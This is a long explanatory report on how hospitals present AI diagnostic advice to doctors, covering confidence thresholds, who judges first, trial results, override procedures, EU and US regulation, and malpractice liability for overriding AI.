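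Suppose that in 100 low-confidence cases, the system is right and the doctor initially wrong in 15, while the doctor is initially right and the system wrong in 25. If the doctor's relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both 60%, he gains nine right answers from the advice and loses ten, so withholding it would be slightly better. A low-confidence warning might make him more sceptical, lowering his relative AI reliance to 40% and raising his relative self-reliance to 80%. He would then gain six right answers and lose five, so showing the advice with a warning would be better than withholding it. A hospital therefore can't choose between display and deferral from the model's accuracy alone. It also needs to know how its doctors respond to a warning.

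*Just how sure are you?* argues for withholding suggestions when the model's confidence is below a threshold, because doctors have to verify every suggestion they see, and a confident mistake takes effort to rule out. Fewer but more reliable suggestions would save that effort. But the threshold can remove only low-confidence suggestions. Doctors would still see the confident mistakes, and might question them less because they know that the system shows only high-confidence suggestions.

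### Whether the doctor does better on the cases handed over

Deferral is based on the assumption that the doctor can solve cases that are hard for the software. This is plausible when the doctor has extra evidence, such as the wheeze, but less so when both are working from the same poor image.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) groups medical images by how much experts agree on them. On one set of 142 images where only 60% of the experts supported the accepted answer, Gemini 3 was right 63% of the time and human readers 66%. Handing images like these over to human readers would take up their time and improve accuracy very little. The scores also understate what both could do, since an answer that only a narrow majority of experts supported may itself be wrong.

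AI can even be strong on the cases that radiologists find hard. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* reversed the usual rule by letting AI replace the radiologist's opinion when the case was uncertain. This raised the AUROC, on a scale of 100, from 83.0 for unaided radiologists to 84.3, slightly above the 84.0 they reached when they saw the AI's interpretation. AI scored 88.1 on the ambiguous cases. Combining both opinions on every case did best, at 88.4. Choosing one reader discards whatever the other noticed, and in this study keeping that information helped more than choosing which reader to rely on.

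The examinations that software keeps should also be checked. In the RSNA study, the software detected 85.4% of cancers when it was certain, while two radiologists detected 88.9%. The software was good enough to save a great deal of work with little change in the overall results, but it did not read the cases it was certain about better than the radiologists did.

### When silence looks like good news

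A doctor may take the absence of a warning to mean that the patient is safe. Suppose a system displays an alert for patients it rates at high risk of a clot, and shows nothing for 1,000 others. It rated 900 of these as low risk with high confidence, and 2% of them have a clot. It withheld its estimate for the other 100 because the estimate was too uncertain, and 20% of them have a clot. Overall, 3.8% of the patients without an alert have a clot, so a doctor learns from experience that the absence of an alert is reassuring. This is badly misleading for the 100 patients whose estimates were withheld, who account for 20 of the 38 clots.

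Low suspicion scores from an AI can change readers' minds. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a mammogram on which six of ten readers marked a harmless area as suspicious when they worked alone. Only two did so when software displayed three marks with suspicion scores between 10% and 35%. The reassurance was correct in that case, but it could equally persuade a reader to withdraw a mark on a real cancer. An AI's agreement can also reassure doctors. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice described a false sense of security when a language model reached the same diagnosis as they had.

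The screen should look different when the system withholds advice than when it reports a low risk. It could show that the system has no reliable estimate for this patient, why, and what to check. A contestable system would also let doctors see the withheld estimate and its grounds on request, preferably after recording their own view.

The system may also withhold advice more often for some groups of patients than for others. The RSNA study found that younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain AI score. In that study, two radiologists read these women's images, as they would have done without AI. In a clinic with only one reader, the same rule would leave these women with an unaided opinion more often than others. Suppose doctors are right about 70% of patients alone and 78% with advice, and the system advises on 90% of one group and 50% of another. Accuracy would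 rise to 77.2% in the first group and 74% in the second, so both would benefit, but a gap of about three percentage points would open between them. If the withheld advice would mostly have been wrong, however, withholding it would protect the second group. A hospital can find out which is the case by comparing final decisions with and without advice in each group.

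## Who judges first, and how much doctors question the system

A hospital that gives its doctors AI advice has to decide when they see it. The doctor treating the breathless woman could read "pulmonary embolism, 30%" before he examines her, or only after he has entered his own diagnosis. The timing may affect whether he questions the advice and whether anyone can tell afterwards that he did.

### Three orders of work

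When the AI goes first, the doctor reads its diagnoses before forming his own view. This order is meant to catch diagnoses he might overlook. For example, he would see embolism at the top of the list before deciding from a patient's wheeze that she has asthma. But he may anchor on the list and examine her mainly to confirm it.

When doctors go first, they commit to a diagnosis and then read the AI's answer as a second opinion. This order is meant to keep the AI from shaping their first impression. It also records what they thought on their own, which the hospital needs to measure their relative self-reliance.

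Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may make a doctor defend that answer when it is wrong. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not the AI was right.

In the remaining order, the doctor and the AI assess the patient independently, and their answers are then compared. This protects the doctor from anchoring on the AI's answer and protects the AI's answer from being steered by the doctor's. A doctor-first system loses the second protection if the doctor pastes in a diagnosis along with the case. Independent assessment takes longer, since the doctor has to do a full assessment and then read a comparison.

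*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence. This favours some form of comparison, but it doesn't show who should judge first.

### Access to a chat model

Goh, Weng and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in late 2023 to test whether a language model improves doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to doctors' scores compared with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 scored 92% on its own and doctors with only conventional resources had a median score of 74%.

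One proposed explanation is that they lacked skill and experience in prompting the model. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) suggest another in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*. They watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases and interviewed them. In open-ended use, the clinicians gave the model plenty of context but treated it as a reference tool. They scanned the output, picked out one detail that confirmed what they thought, and moved on. Doctors who read this way are unlikely to find the model's mistakes or their own.

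### The Tool to Teammate trial

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more structured procedure would help. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and invite discussion. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, completed 254 written cases based on real patients. The cases and scoring were the same as in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

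In the AI-first arm, 27 doctors pasted the case into the system and could read its diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second arm, 43 doctors first answered using their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and revised or kept their answers.

The system also wrote a synthesis of the two opinions. For each diagnosis, the synthesis included its source (the doctor, the AI or both) and a brief critique of the case for it. Doctors in the AI-second arm received the synthesis automatically, and those in the AI-first arm could ask for it.

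Physicians who didn't know the source of each answer graded it out of 19 points. Fifteen points were for plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps.

| | Cases scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 146 | 75% |
| Doctors, AI second | 146 | 82% |
| Doctors, AI first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

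The article gives the AI's own score as 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results. The higher figure is probably the median, which the discussion gives as 89.5%. Since the doctors' scores are averages, 87% is the fairer figure to compare them with. The difference between the AI alone and the doctors who used it was not statistically significant.

The first two rows of the table cover the same doctors. Everett and colleagues used the AI-second arm's initial answers as the baseline, so the 6.8-point gain is how much those doctors improved after seeing the AI's response. But they also got a second look at the case, and no group took a second look without AI, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the advice.

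The AI-first result is more reliable because it compares different doctors whom the researchers assigned at random. The AI-first doctors scored 9.9 points above the baseline (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15). The uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five doctors but didn't account for this in their analysis.

The two orders did not differ significantly overall. The AI-first arm was 3.0 points ahead (interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so the result does not rule out a moderate advantage.

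The final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, were worth four points. The AI-first arm scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these (interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of one point. The interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers treated each case as if it came from a different doctor, although most doctors completed several.

A higher score also doesn't mean that the AI-first doctors questioned the system more effectively. The AI scored 87% alone, so copying its answers would have raised the average in either arm. The trial measured the quality of the final answers, not how often doctors rejected bad advice or accepted good advice.

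The before-and-after scores in the AI-second arm come closer to measuring this. After doctors read the AI's response, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, fell in 12, by a total of 13 points, and stayed the same in 83. (These published counts add up to one more case than the arm contained.) The advice therefore helped far more than it hurt in these cases, but a doctor's answer still got worse in about one case in twelve.

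### How much the doctors questioned it

Fourteen of the 43 doctors in the AI-second arm wrote nothing to the system beyond the required case and answers, compared with three of the 27 in the AI-first arm. All 14 changed their answers after reading the system's response, without questioning it or objecting to it. They may still have weighed the critique carefully, and a change could be as small as listing one more finding against a diagnosis.

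Doctors sometimes wrote more to the system without questioning it more. Those in the AI-second arm were more likely than those in the AI-first arm to thank or praise it, with messages such as "Yes, that is a great thought".

In the AI-first arm, one doctor caught a factual error. The system described a patient as having a fever. When the doctor objected that the case didn't mention one, its reply confirmed that a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) was below the usual threshold. The doctor could settle this quickly because the temperature was in the case text, but disputing how much weight a finding deserves would have been harder.

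The AI's second opinions were also less independent than the design intended. The instructions told the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both at once. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases from two of the six vignettes. The model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases, where it had not received the doctor's answers.

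Neither arm kept the doctor's and the AI's assessments independent of each other, although the abstract describes them as independent. In one arm the doctor could see the AI's answer before giving their own, and in the other the AI received the doctor's. A fairer test of independent judgment would have the software analyse the case alone, hide the result until the doctor had answered, and then write the comparison.

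Everett and colleagues credit their custom design for the improvement that Goh and colleagues didn't find. That is plausible, since doctors without AI and the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But no group in the later trial used unmodified GPT-4. Its participants were also more familiar with generative AI, as only 8% were first-time users, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Everett and colleagues describe their trial as exploratory.

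### Good advice left unused

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated with a randomised study from April 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues let doctors decide when to consult the AI. The 100 cases came from electronic consultations, in which a doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient, with identifying details removed. For each case, at least three physicians had rated the possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient.

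In the study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases, for a total of 606 plans. They handled two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to a chat assistant running GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial AI products. Each plan's score combined the share of its actions that the experts considered appropriate with the share of all appropriate actions that it included. Actions with more serious consequences counted for more.

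Plans scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap was larger between plans written with AI and those written without it, but doctors who chose to use AI may have differed from the others in skill or in the cases they had. Doctors assisted by AI still scored below several leading models working alone.

Physicians sent the supplied assistant at least one message in 222 cases. Most conversations were short, with an average of 1.8 exchanges per case. Physicians who sent more messages did not write better plans, so longer conversations alone don't seem to be enough to improve them.

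Wu and colleagues found that the assistant suggested many appropriate actions that the physicians then left out. The physicians also included appropriate actions that the assistant missed. Adding everything the assistant suggested to their own plans would have raised the physicians' scores above the assistant's in the same conversations.

This doesn't mean doctors should accept every suggestion. The scoring counts harm to the patient but not cost or the burden on the health system, so a plan can gain points by including more tests and referrals than a clinic could provide. It can also count an action as missing when the doctor took it for granted and didn't write it down. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that generalists may not see all the counselling and follow-up as part of their answer. Still, the scoring penalises inappropriate actions, and the assistant's suggestions would have improved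 the plans even after that penalty.

Radiologists have shown a similar reluctance. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them by AUROC, yet their average accuracy didn't improve with its help. He attributed this to automation neglect, meaning they gave the AI's output too little weight.

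### Designs that slow the doctor down

Some designers add friction, meaning steps that make the AI's advice slower or harder to accept. The software might require doctors to give their own answer first, make them wait for the AI's, or question them before they change their minds. In a non-medical experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) found that such steps reduced over-reliance on the AI more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

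In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu had 96 hospital physicians each diagnose ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam. The physicians answered first, then saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2, and could revise their answer if the two diagnoses disagreed. Three of the four groups also read a statement about how physicians and AI developers share responsibility, then saw a prompt matching that statement before giving a final answer.

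| What the physicians read about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and developers are equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Responsibility is "dynamic", with cues at points of disagreement | 71.7% |

Only the dynamic version improved accuracy significantly, by 12.5 percentage points. The full-responsibility group also received a prompt but did not improve, so interrupting doctors only to remind them of their duty may not help. The equal-responsibility group may have done worse, although that difference could be due to chance.

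With only 24 physicians in each group, the size of the improvement is uncertain. It may also have come more from physicians accepting the AI's correct advice than from rejecting its errors, because language models tend to do well on exam questions. When a physician and the AI gave the same diagnosis, the software moved on to the next case, so a shared mistake went unquestioned.

In another randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the software signalled which recommendations doctors should doubt. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors inserted by the researchers. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red,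 amber or green light. The researchers derived this rating from the average of three other language models.

The group with these nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is better evidence about questioning wrong advice than the Tool to Teammate trial, because half the recommendations were deliberately wrong. But the overall score doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting the wrong advice and how much from trusting the correct advice.

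The warning lights also depend on other models detecting the mistake. Those models may easily detect an error that a researcher planted, but miss one that all language models tend to make, or one in the patient's record, such as the breathless woman's knee operation.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

A system can also leave out the recommendation, an approach the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 and called evaluative AI. The doctor chooses which diagnoses to consider, and the system gives the evidence for and against each. This resembles an argument graph without the final calculation. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues have developed related designs, including a "judicial" protocol that gives the doctor explanations supporting rival answers.

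For the breathless woman, such a system would list the low blood oxygen and the knee operation as evidence for embolism, and the lifelong asthma as evidence for the alternative. The doctor would have to weigh this evidence himself, which might lead him to ask her about the operation. He might also underestimate the risk of a clot because the system gave him no 30% estimate. Presenting both sides can also mislead doctors if the system finds two reasonable arguments for a diagnosis that is almost certainly wrong.

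In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried a broader version of this idea with 25 physicians treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They designed eight kinds of cue, including unusual features of the patient, what other doctors did in similar cases, and a recommended plan. In one prototype, the doctor selected a treatment plan, saw the predicted risk that the patient would later need a second-line drug, and could then try another plan and compare the two.

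The physicians thought aloud as they worked. Some cues helped them resolve contradictions in the case, and others led them to consider alternatives. They valued cues that gave them new information about a complicated patient. These findings concern how doctors reason with the information and don't establish whether patients would receive better treatment.

The predictions in such a prototype can also mislead, because doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients. Unless the model corrects for this, a plan may look risky only because the patients who received it in the past were sicker.

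The clinicians Rahdari and colleagues observed also examined the AI's reasoning more critically when the model played a specialist to whom they had to write a formal clinical note, and when a fixed visual display let them compare several parts of its reasoning at once. However, they disliked probabilities and screens with several layers. Clinicians may therefore not read a display that contains all the evidence if it takes too many clicks to open.

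### What extra scrutiny costs

In the Tool to Teammate trial, cases took an average of 688 seconds when the doctor went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers removed six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the doctor-first average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. Over 20 patients, an extra 57 to 92 seconds each would add 19 to 31 minutes. Rahdari and colleagues describe another trial, in which 92 physicians wrote better management plans with GPT-4 but spent longer on each case.

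Doctors didn't seem to resent having to answer first. In the AI-second arm, 95% said they would use the tool in their daily work, almost the same as the 96% in the AI-first arm. But these were paid volunteers in a single one-hour session, and many probably already viewed AI favourably. Doctors might be less willing to answer first at the end of a night shift.

Friction can also make doctors reject good advice. Whether it improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right when the doctor is wrong, compared with the reverse. In the CORA dermatology study described earlier, only CORA was right in 171 decisions, and only the doctor was right in 48. With those numbers, a step that lowered relative AI reliance by one percentage point would have to raise relative self-reliance by about 3.6 points to keep accuracy the same. If the two kinds of disagreement were equally common, one point would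 be enough. Trials in which half the advice is wrong therefore make friction look more useful than it would be with a more accurate system.

The balance changes if some errors do more harm than others. A hospital might accept several rejected suggestions for a skin cream in exchange for one prevented overdose. It could therefore slow doctors down only when the advice would be dangerous if wrong.

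The software could also interrupt the doctor only when he and the AI disagree. In the earlier example of 200 cases, they disagreed in between 70 and 90. A 30-second check on every case would take 100 minutes, while checking only the disagreements would take 35 to 45. The software can detect a disagreement only if the doctor has recorded his own answer, which takes up some of the time saved. It would also never interrupt him when he and the AI had made the same mistake.

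## The doctor's final authority in design, law and liability

If a doctor and an AI system still disagree after a second look, the doctor usually decides. A designer can formally satisfy this rule with a "dismiss" button, but whether the doctor can really decide depends on the rest of the design, the law and liability.

### What authority takes besides a button

Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI*, argues that oversight requires more than a clinician's presence. The clinician needs enough information and opportunity to understand the decision, and the power to alter, suspend or reverse its consequences. Yu also cites a proposal that oversight depends on epistemic capacity (knowing enough to judge), cognitive space (having the attention to judge), decisional authority (having permission to decide) and intervention effectiveness (being able to change what happens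 to the patient).

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* points out that a doctor who knows all about a system still needs the separate skill of fitting its advice into his own reasoning. Few doctors have had help learning this skill. In a survey of 1,007 US clinicians reported by HealthDay (2026), 89% had used AI at work in the past year, but only 20% had received formal training in it.

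Of the conditions for effective oversight, time is probably the one most often missing. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that a human in the loop achieves little when clinicians can't reliably detect errors, have no time to question outputs, or face too many of them. Checking 40 recommendations in a shift at 90 seconds each would take a doctor an hour, and few rotas set aside that time.

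A doctor can also run out of time to change the outcome. Some systems act first and let staff review the action afterwards, which *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls human-on-the-loop. If the breathless woman's hospital let the software order her CT scan, her doctor could cancel it only until a technician injected the dye.

Finally, doctors must be able to use their authority without being penalized for it. The penalty may be a lawsuit, a long form to fill out, or a low ranking from a manager who ranks doctors by how often they follow the AI.

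### An override step by step

Suppose the breathless woman's doctor decides against the scan. A usable override could work like this.

1. He enters the order he wants, and it takes effect at once. If he had to justify himself first, a sick patient would wait for the paperwork.
2. He picks a reason from a short list and can add a line of text: "Knee operation postponed, patient confirms." In an emergency he does this later.
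3. The software saves what was on his screen. That includes the model's version, the 30% estimate, the 15% threshold, the three entries behind the estimate, any warnings, and his own diagnosis if he recorded one beforehand. Without this snapshot, a reviewer who opened the corrected record months later would find a 12% risk and wonder what he had objected to.
4. A senior doctor and someone who knows the software review the disagreement and find out what happened to the patient. They also review a sample of the recommendations that doctors accepted, since the errors nobody noticed are among those.
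5. If they confirm a fault, they pass it to someone who can correct it, and the doctor hears the result.

The reason determines where the report should go.

| Reason for the override | In the running case | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded fact is wrong | The knee operation never took place | The team that runs the booking software |
| A relevant fact is missing | The patient wheezes | The developer, if a new field would help |
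| The inference is doubtful | Salbutamol had raised her heart rate | The developer |
| The threshold doesn't suit this patient | Her poor kidneys make the dye riskier | The hospital's clinical lead |
| The patient declines | She refuses the scan | Nobody, since the advice may have been right |

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a simple procedure for software that reads prostate MRI scans. If the image is poor or the output doesn't fit the scan, the user sends the case to a radiologist and documents why.

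Even a short form favours the AI if accepting its advice takes one click and refusing it takes five. A hospital could reduce the imbalance by also asking for a reason in a random sample of acceptances. This would take a little time, but reviewers could then compare the overrides with those acceptances.

### Why overrides make poor training labels

An override records what a doctor did, and the doctor may have been wrong. A developer who retrains the model on thousands of recorded overrides, treating each one as a mistake by the AI, could therefore train it to repeat doctors' errors.

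Suppose doctors review 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. They override 40 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones, so 40 of the 130 overrides, or 31%, are justified. A developer who used the doctors' decisions as labels would label 90 right recommendations as wrong and 60 wrong ones as right. These 150 false labels would outnumber the AI's 100 errors.

Retraining on a justified override can also introduce errors into the model. The woman's doctor is right to discount a knee operation that never happened, but her uncorrected record still lists one. Retraining on "recent knee replacement, scan not needed" would push the model towards ignoring a real risk factor. If he overrode the advice because of the wheeze, which the model has no field for, retraining would link his decision to whatever else was in the record.

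Outcomes don't always show whether the doctor or the system was right, either. Patients whose scans doctors cancel are the least likely to get the test that would show this, so the hospital has to follow them up, for example by checking whether they returned with a clot. And if doctors accept a mistaken recommendation because of automation bias, retraining the system on their decisions reinforces the mistake.

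Overrides are better used to select cases for reviewers to label. *Generating Real-World Evidence* counts edits, overrides and rejections as evidence about a system in use, and describes audit and adjudication as ways to identify failures. It also describes silent deployment, in which the software logs its outputs without showing them to anyone. Staff can then compare the outputs with patient outcomes that the software did not influence.

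The override rate is useful mainly as an alarm. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists it with calibration and missing values as things to monitor after deployment. A jump from 5% to 15% in a week suggests something has changed, perhaps the feed from the booking software. A steady 5% could mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes close to requiring a real override. Article 14 obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 obliges organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the articles cover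 most of the conditions above, but neither mentions time for oversight or protects a doctor from blame for an override that turns out badly.

The older EU regulation on medical devices does not specifically require human oversight. According to *The AI Act and the MDR*, it only calls for safety mechanisms, which might imply an override.

Article 14 of the Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, but it does not require a doctor to approve every output. The prostate software, for instance, is semi-autonomous and passes only uncertain cases to manual review. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* therefore overstates the rule in saying that high-risk systems cannot operate autonomously under the Act.

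Hospitals and developers don't have to meet these duties yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside approval under other EU laws. The first group includes sorting emergency patients by urgency, and the second includes most diagnostic software that counts as a medical device.

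Article 86 also gives patients a right to an explanation. A patient who believes that a significant decision based on a high-risk system has harmed her health, safety or rights can ask the hospital what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A patient whom triage software had put at the back of the queue could claim it, but the breathless woman probably couldn't if the hospital's system only suggested diagnoses. The doctor gains nothing directly from Article 86, but he would probably have to supply much of the explanation, which would be far easier with a saved record of what the system had shown him.

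### The American test

In US law, a clinician's ability to check the advice helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software for health professionals if it meets four conditions.

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
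- It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that he doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, advises developers to meet the last condition by describing in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how it reaches its recommendations, and what data and testing support it. The agency has treated urgency as an obstacle, because a doctor who must act at once has no time for review.

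Software that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device. The FDA also regulates software that reads scans as a device, however well that software explains itself. The test covers only whether a doctor could review the basis for a recommendation. The study by Jabbour and colleagues showed that a doctor may still miss an error that is visible on the screen.

Regulators and legislators are still changing the rules. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considered evaluating generative AI devices much as physicians are evaluated, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that California passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. The law places this duty on the employer, who controls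 the rotas and the forms.

### How mock jurors judge an override

A doctor who may lawfully reject the AI's advice can still lose a malpractice case for doing so. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this in a study published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. They gave 1,334 US adults a written case about a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. For 652 of them, the abnormality was a brain bleed that led to irreversible brain damage, and for the other 682 it was a lung cancer that killed the patient.

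The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of each case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes the versions. The results for the brain bleed come from Medicine@Brown (2025), Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology.

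| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| It also missed the bleed, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | about a third |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |
| It found the bleed, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% |

In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the tumour and 63.5% when it had missed it too.

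With about 130 people per version, the 22.9-point gap between an AI that found the bleed and one that missed it has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 34 points. The six-point gap between an AI that missed it and no AI could easily be due to chance. So an AI that disagrees with the radiologist clearly hurts the radiologist's defence, but one that agrees may not help it.

The error rates had an odd effect. If half of the AI's alarms are false, each alarm still means an even chance of a brain bleed, which should make any radiologist look again. Yet telling participants this figure cut the share siding with the plaintiff by 24 points. The 1% figure can be equally uninformative. If only 1% of such scans show a bleed, a program that called every scan normal would also be wrong about 1% of the scans it cleared. Participants may have responded to learning that the AI makes mistakes at all.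 In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein similarly suggests that people engage in "magical thinking about AI" and believe it to be more accurate than it is.

The percentages won't carry over to a courtroom, because real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. But jurors will still see a biased sample of overrides. When a radiologist rightly dismisses a false alarm, no patient is injured and no one sues, so jurors see only the overrides that went wrong.

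Doctors can respond by following the AI to protect themselves. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports Bernstein's concern about such defensive medicine, which adds cost and anxiety. If fear of a lawsuit leads the breathless woman's doctor to count a missed embolism as nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan, his threshold for ordering a scan falls from the hospital's 15% to 10%. He then scans patients with risks between 10% and 15%, and exposes them to the dye, to protect himself.

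The order of work may change the legal risk. Bernstein and colleagues ran a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which a radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Participants sided with the plaintiff less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice than when he had read it once (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). According to Penn State Health News (2026), the difference comes from how the AI fits into the clinician's work. This gives doctors a reason to record a careful second look, but they would also benefit from one done only as a formality.

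### The call for a liability shield

On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the policy would place liability on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor when a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Judging by the mock jurors, that disclosure could help a doctor in court even without such laws.

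A month earlier, the AMA had released a framework that splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that decide who pays when a claim succeeds. Neither the framework nor the new policy is law.

The AMA's complaint is reasonable, because a doctor who has 90 seconds and can't see the system's reasons has very little control. Yet Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, because physicians appear to control the technology.

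But protecting doctors from liability for every override would also protect careless overrides. A doctor who ignored a correct warning without reading it would be protected, while one who followed wrong advice might still be sued, so the legally safest habit would be to ignore the AI. The proposed vendor liability wouldn't remove this imbalance, since even a well-calibrated system can be wrong about a patient without being defective.

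Legislators could instead protect overrides for which the doctor recorded a clinical reason at the time. The breathless woman's doctor would qualify by writing one line about the postponed operation. But a plaintiff's lawyer could obtain these records and use them against the doctor, and a doctor who fears this will write as little as possible.

### The case against the doctor's last word

All of this assumes that patients gain when the doctor has the final say. In an August 2026 opinion essay in *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that this arrangement may soon leave patients worse off. Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the opening of the essay, claims that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing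 and managing chronic disease. It adds that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, making doctors responsible for correcting its errors is likely to worsen the results.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) relies mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining people with AI improved results when people alone outperformed the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues blame this drop on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and on the loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI.

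The arithmetic of overrides supports them up to a point. Let p be the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, c the share of its wrong ones that the doctor corrects, and o the share of its right ones that he overturns. His last word raises accuracy only if

c / o > p / (1 − p)

When the AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor's overrides raise accuracy only if the doctor is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. When the AI is right 98% of the time, the doctor must be more than 49 times as likely. The doctors in the example of 1,000 recommendations corrected 40% of the wrong ones and overturned 10% of the right ones, a ratio of four, so they lowered accuracy from 90% to 85%. With an AI that was right 70% of the time, the same doctors would have raised accuracy to 75%.

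However, some errors are more harmful than others. Those doctors prevented 40 errors and introduced 90, so patients would still have been better off if the prevented errors were on average more than 2.25 times as harmful as the introduced ones. The ratio of errors prevented to errors introduced also depends on why doctors override the system. A doctor who has learned from the patient that an operation never happened is very likely to be right, while a doctor with a vague feeling that the estimate is too high is much less likely to be. A hospital that recorded doctors' reasons could find out which kinds of override prevent more harm than they cause.

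### Physicians who didn't learn from outcomes

Supporters of giving doctors final authority expect them to notice when a system keeps making mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

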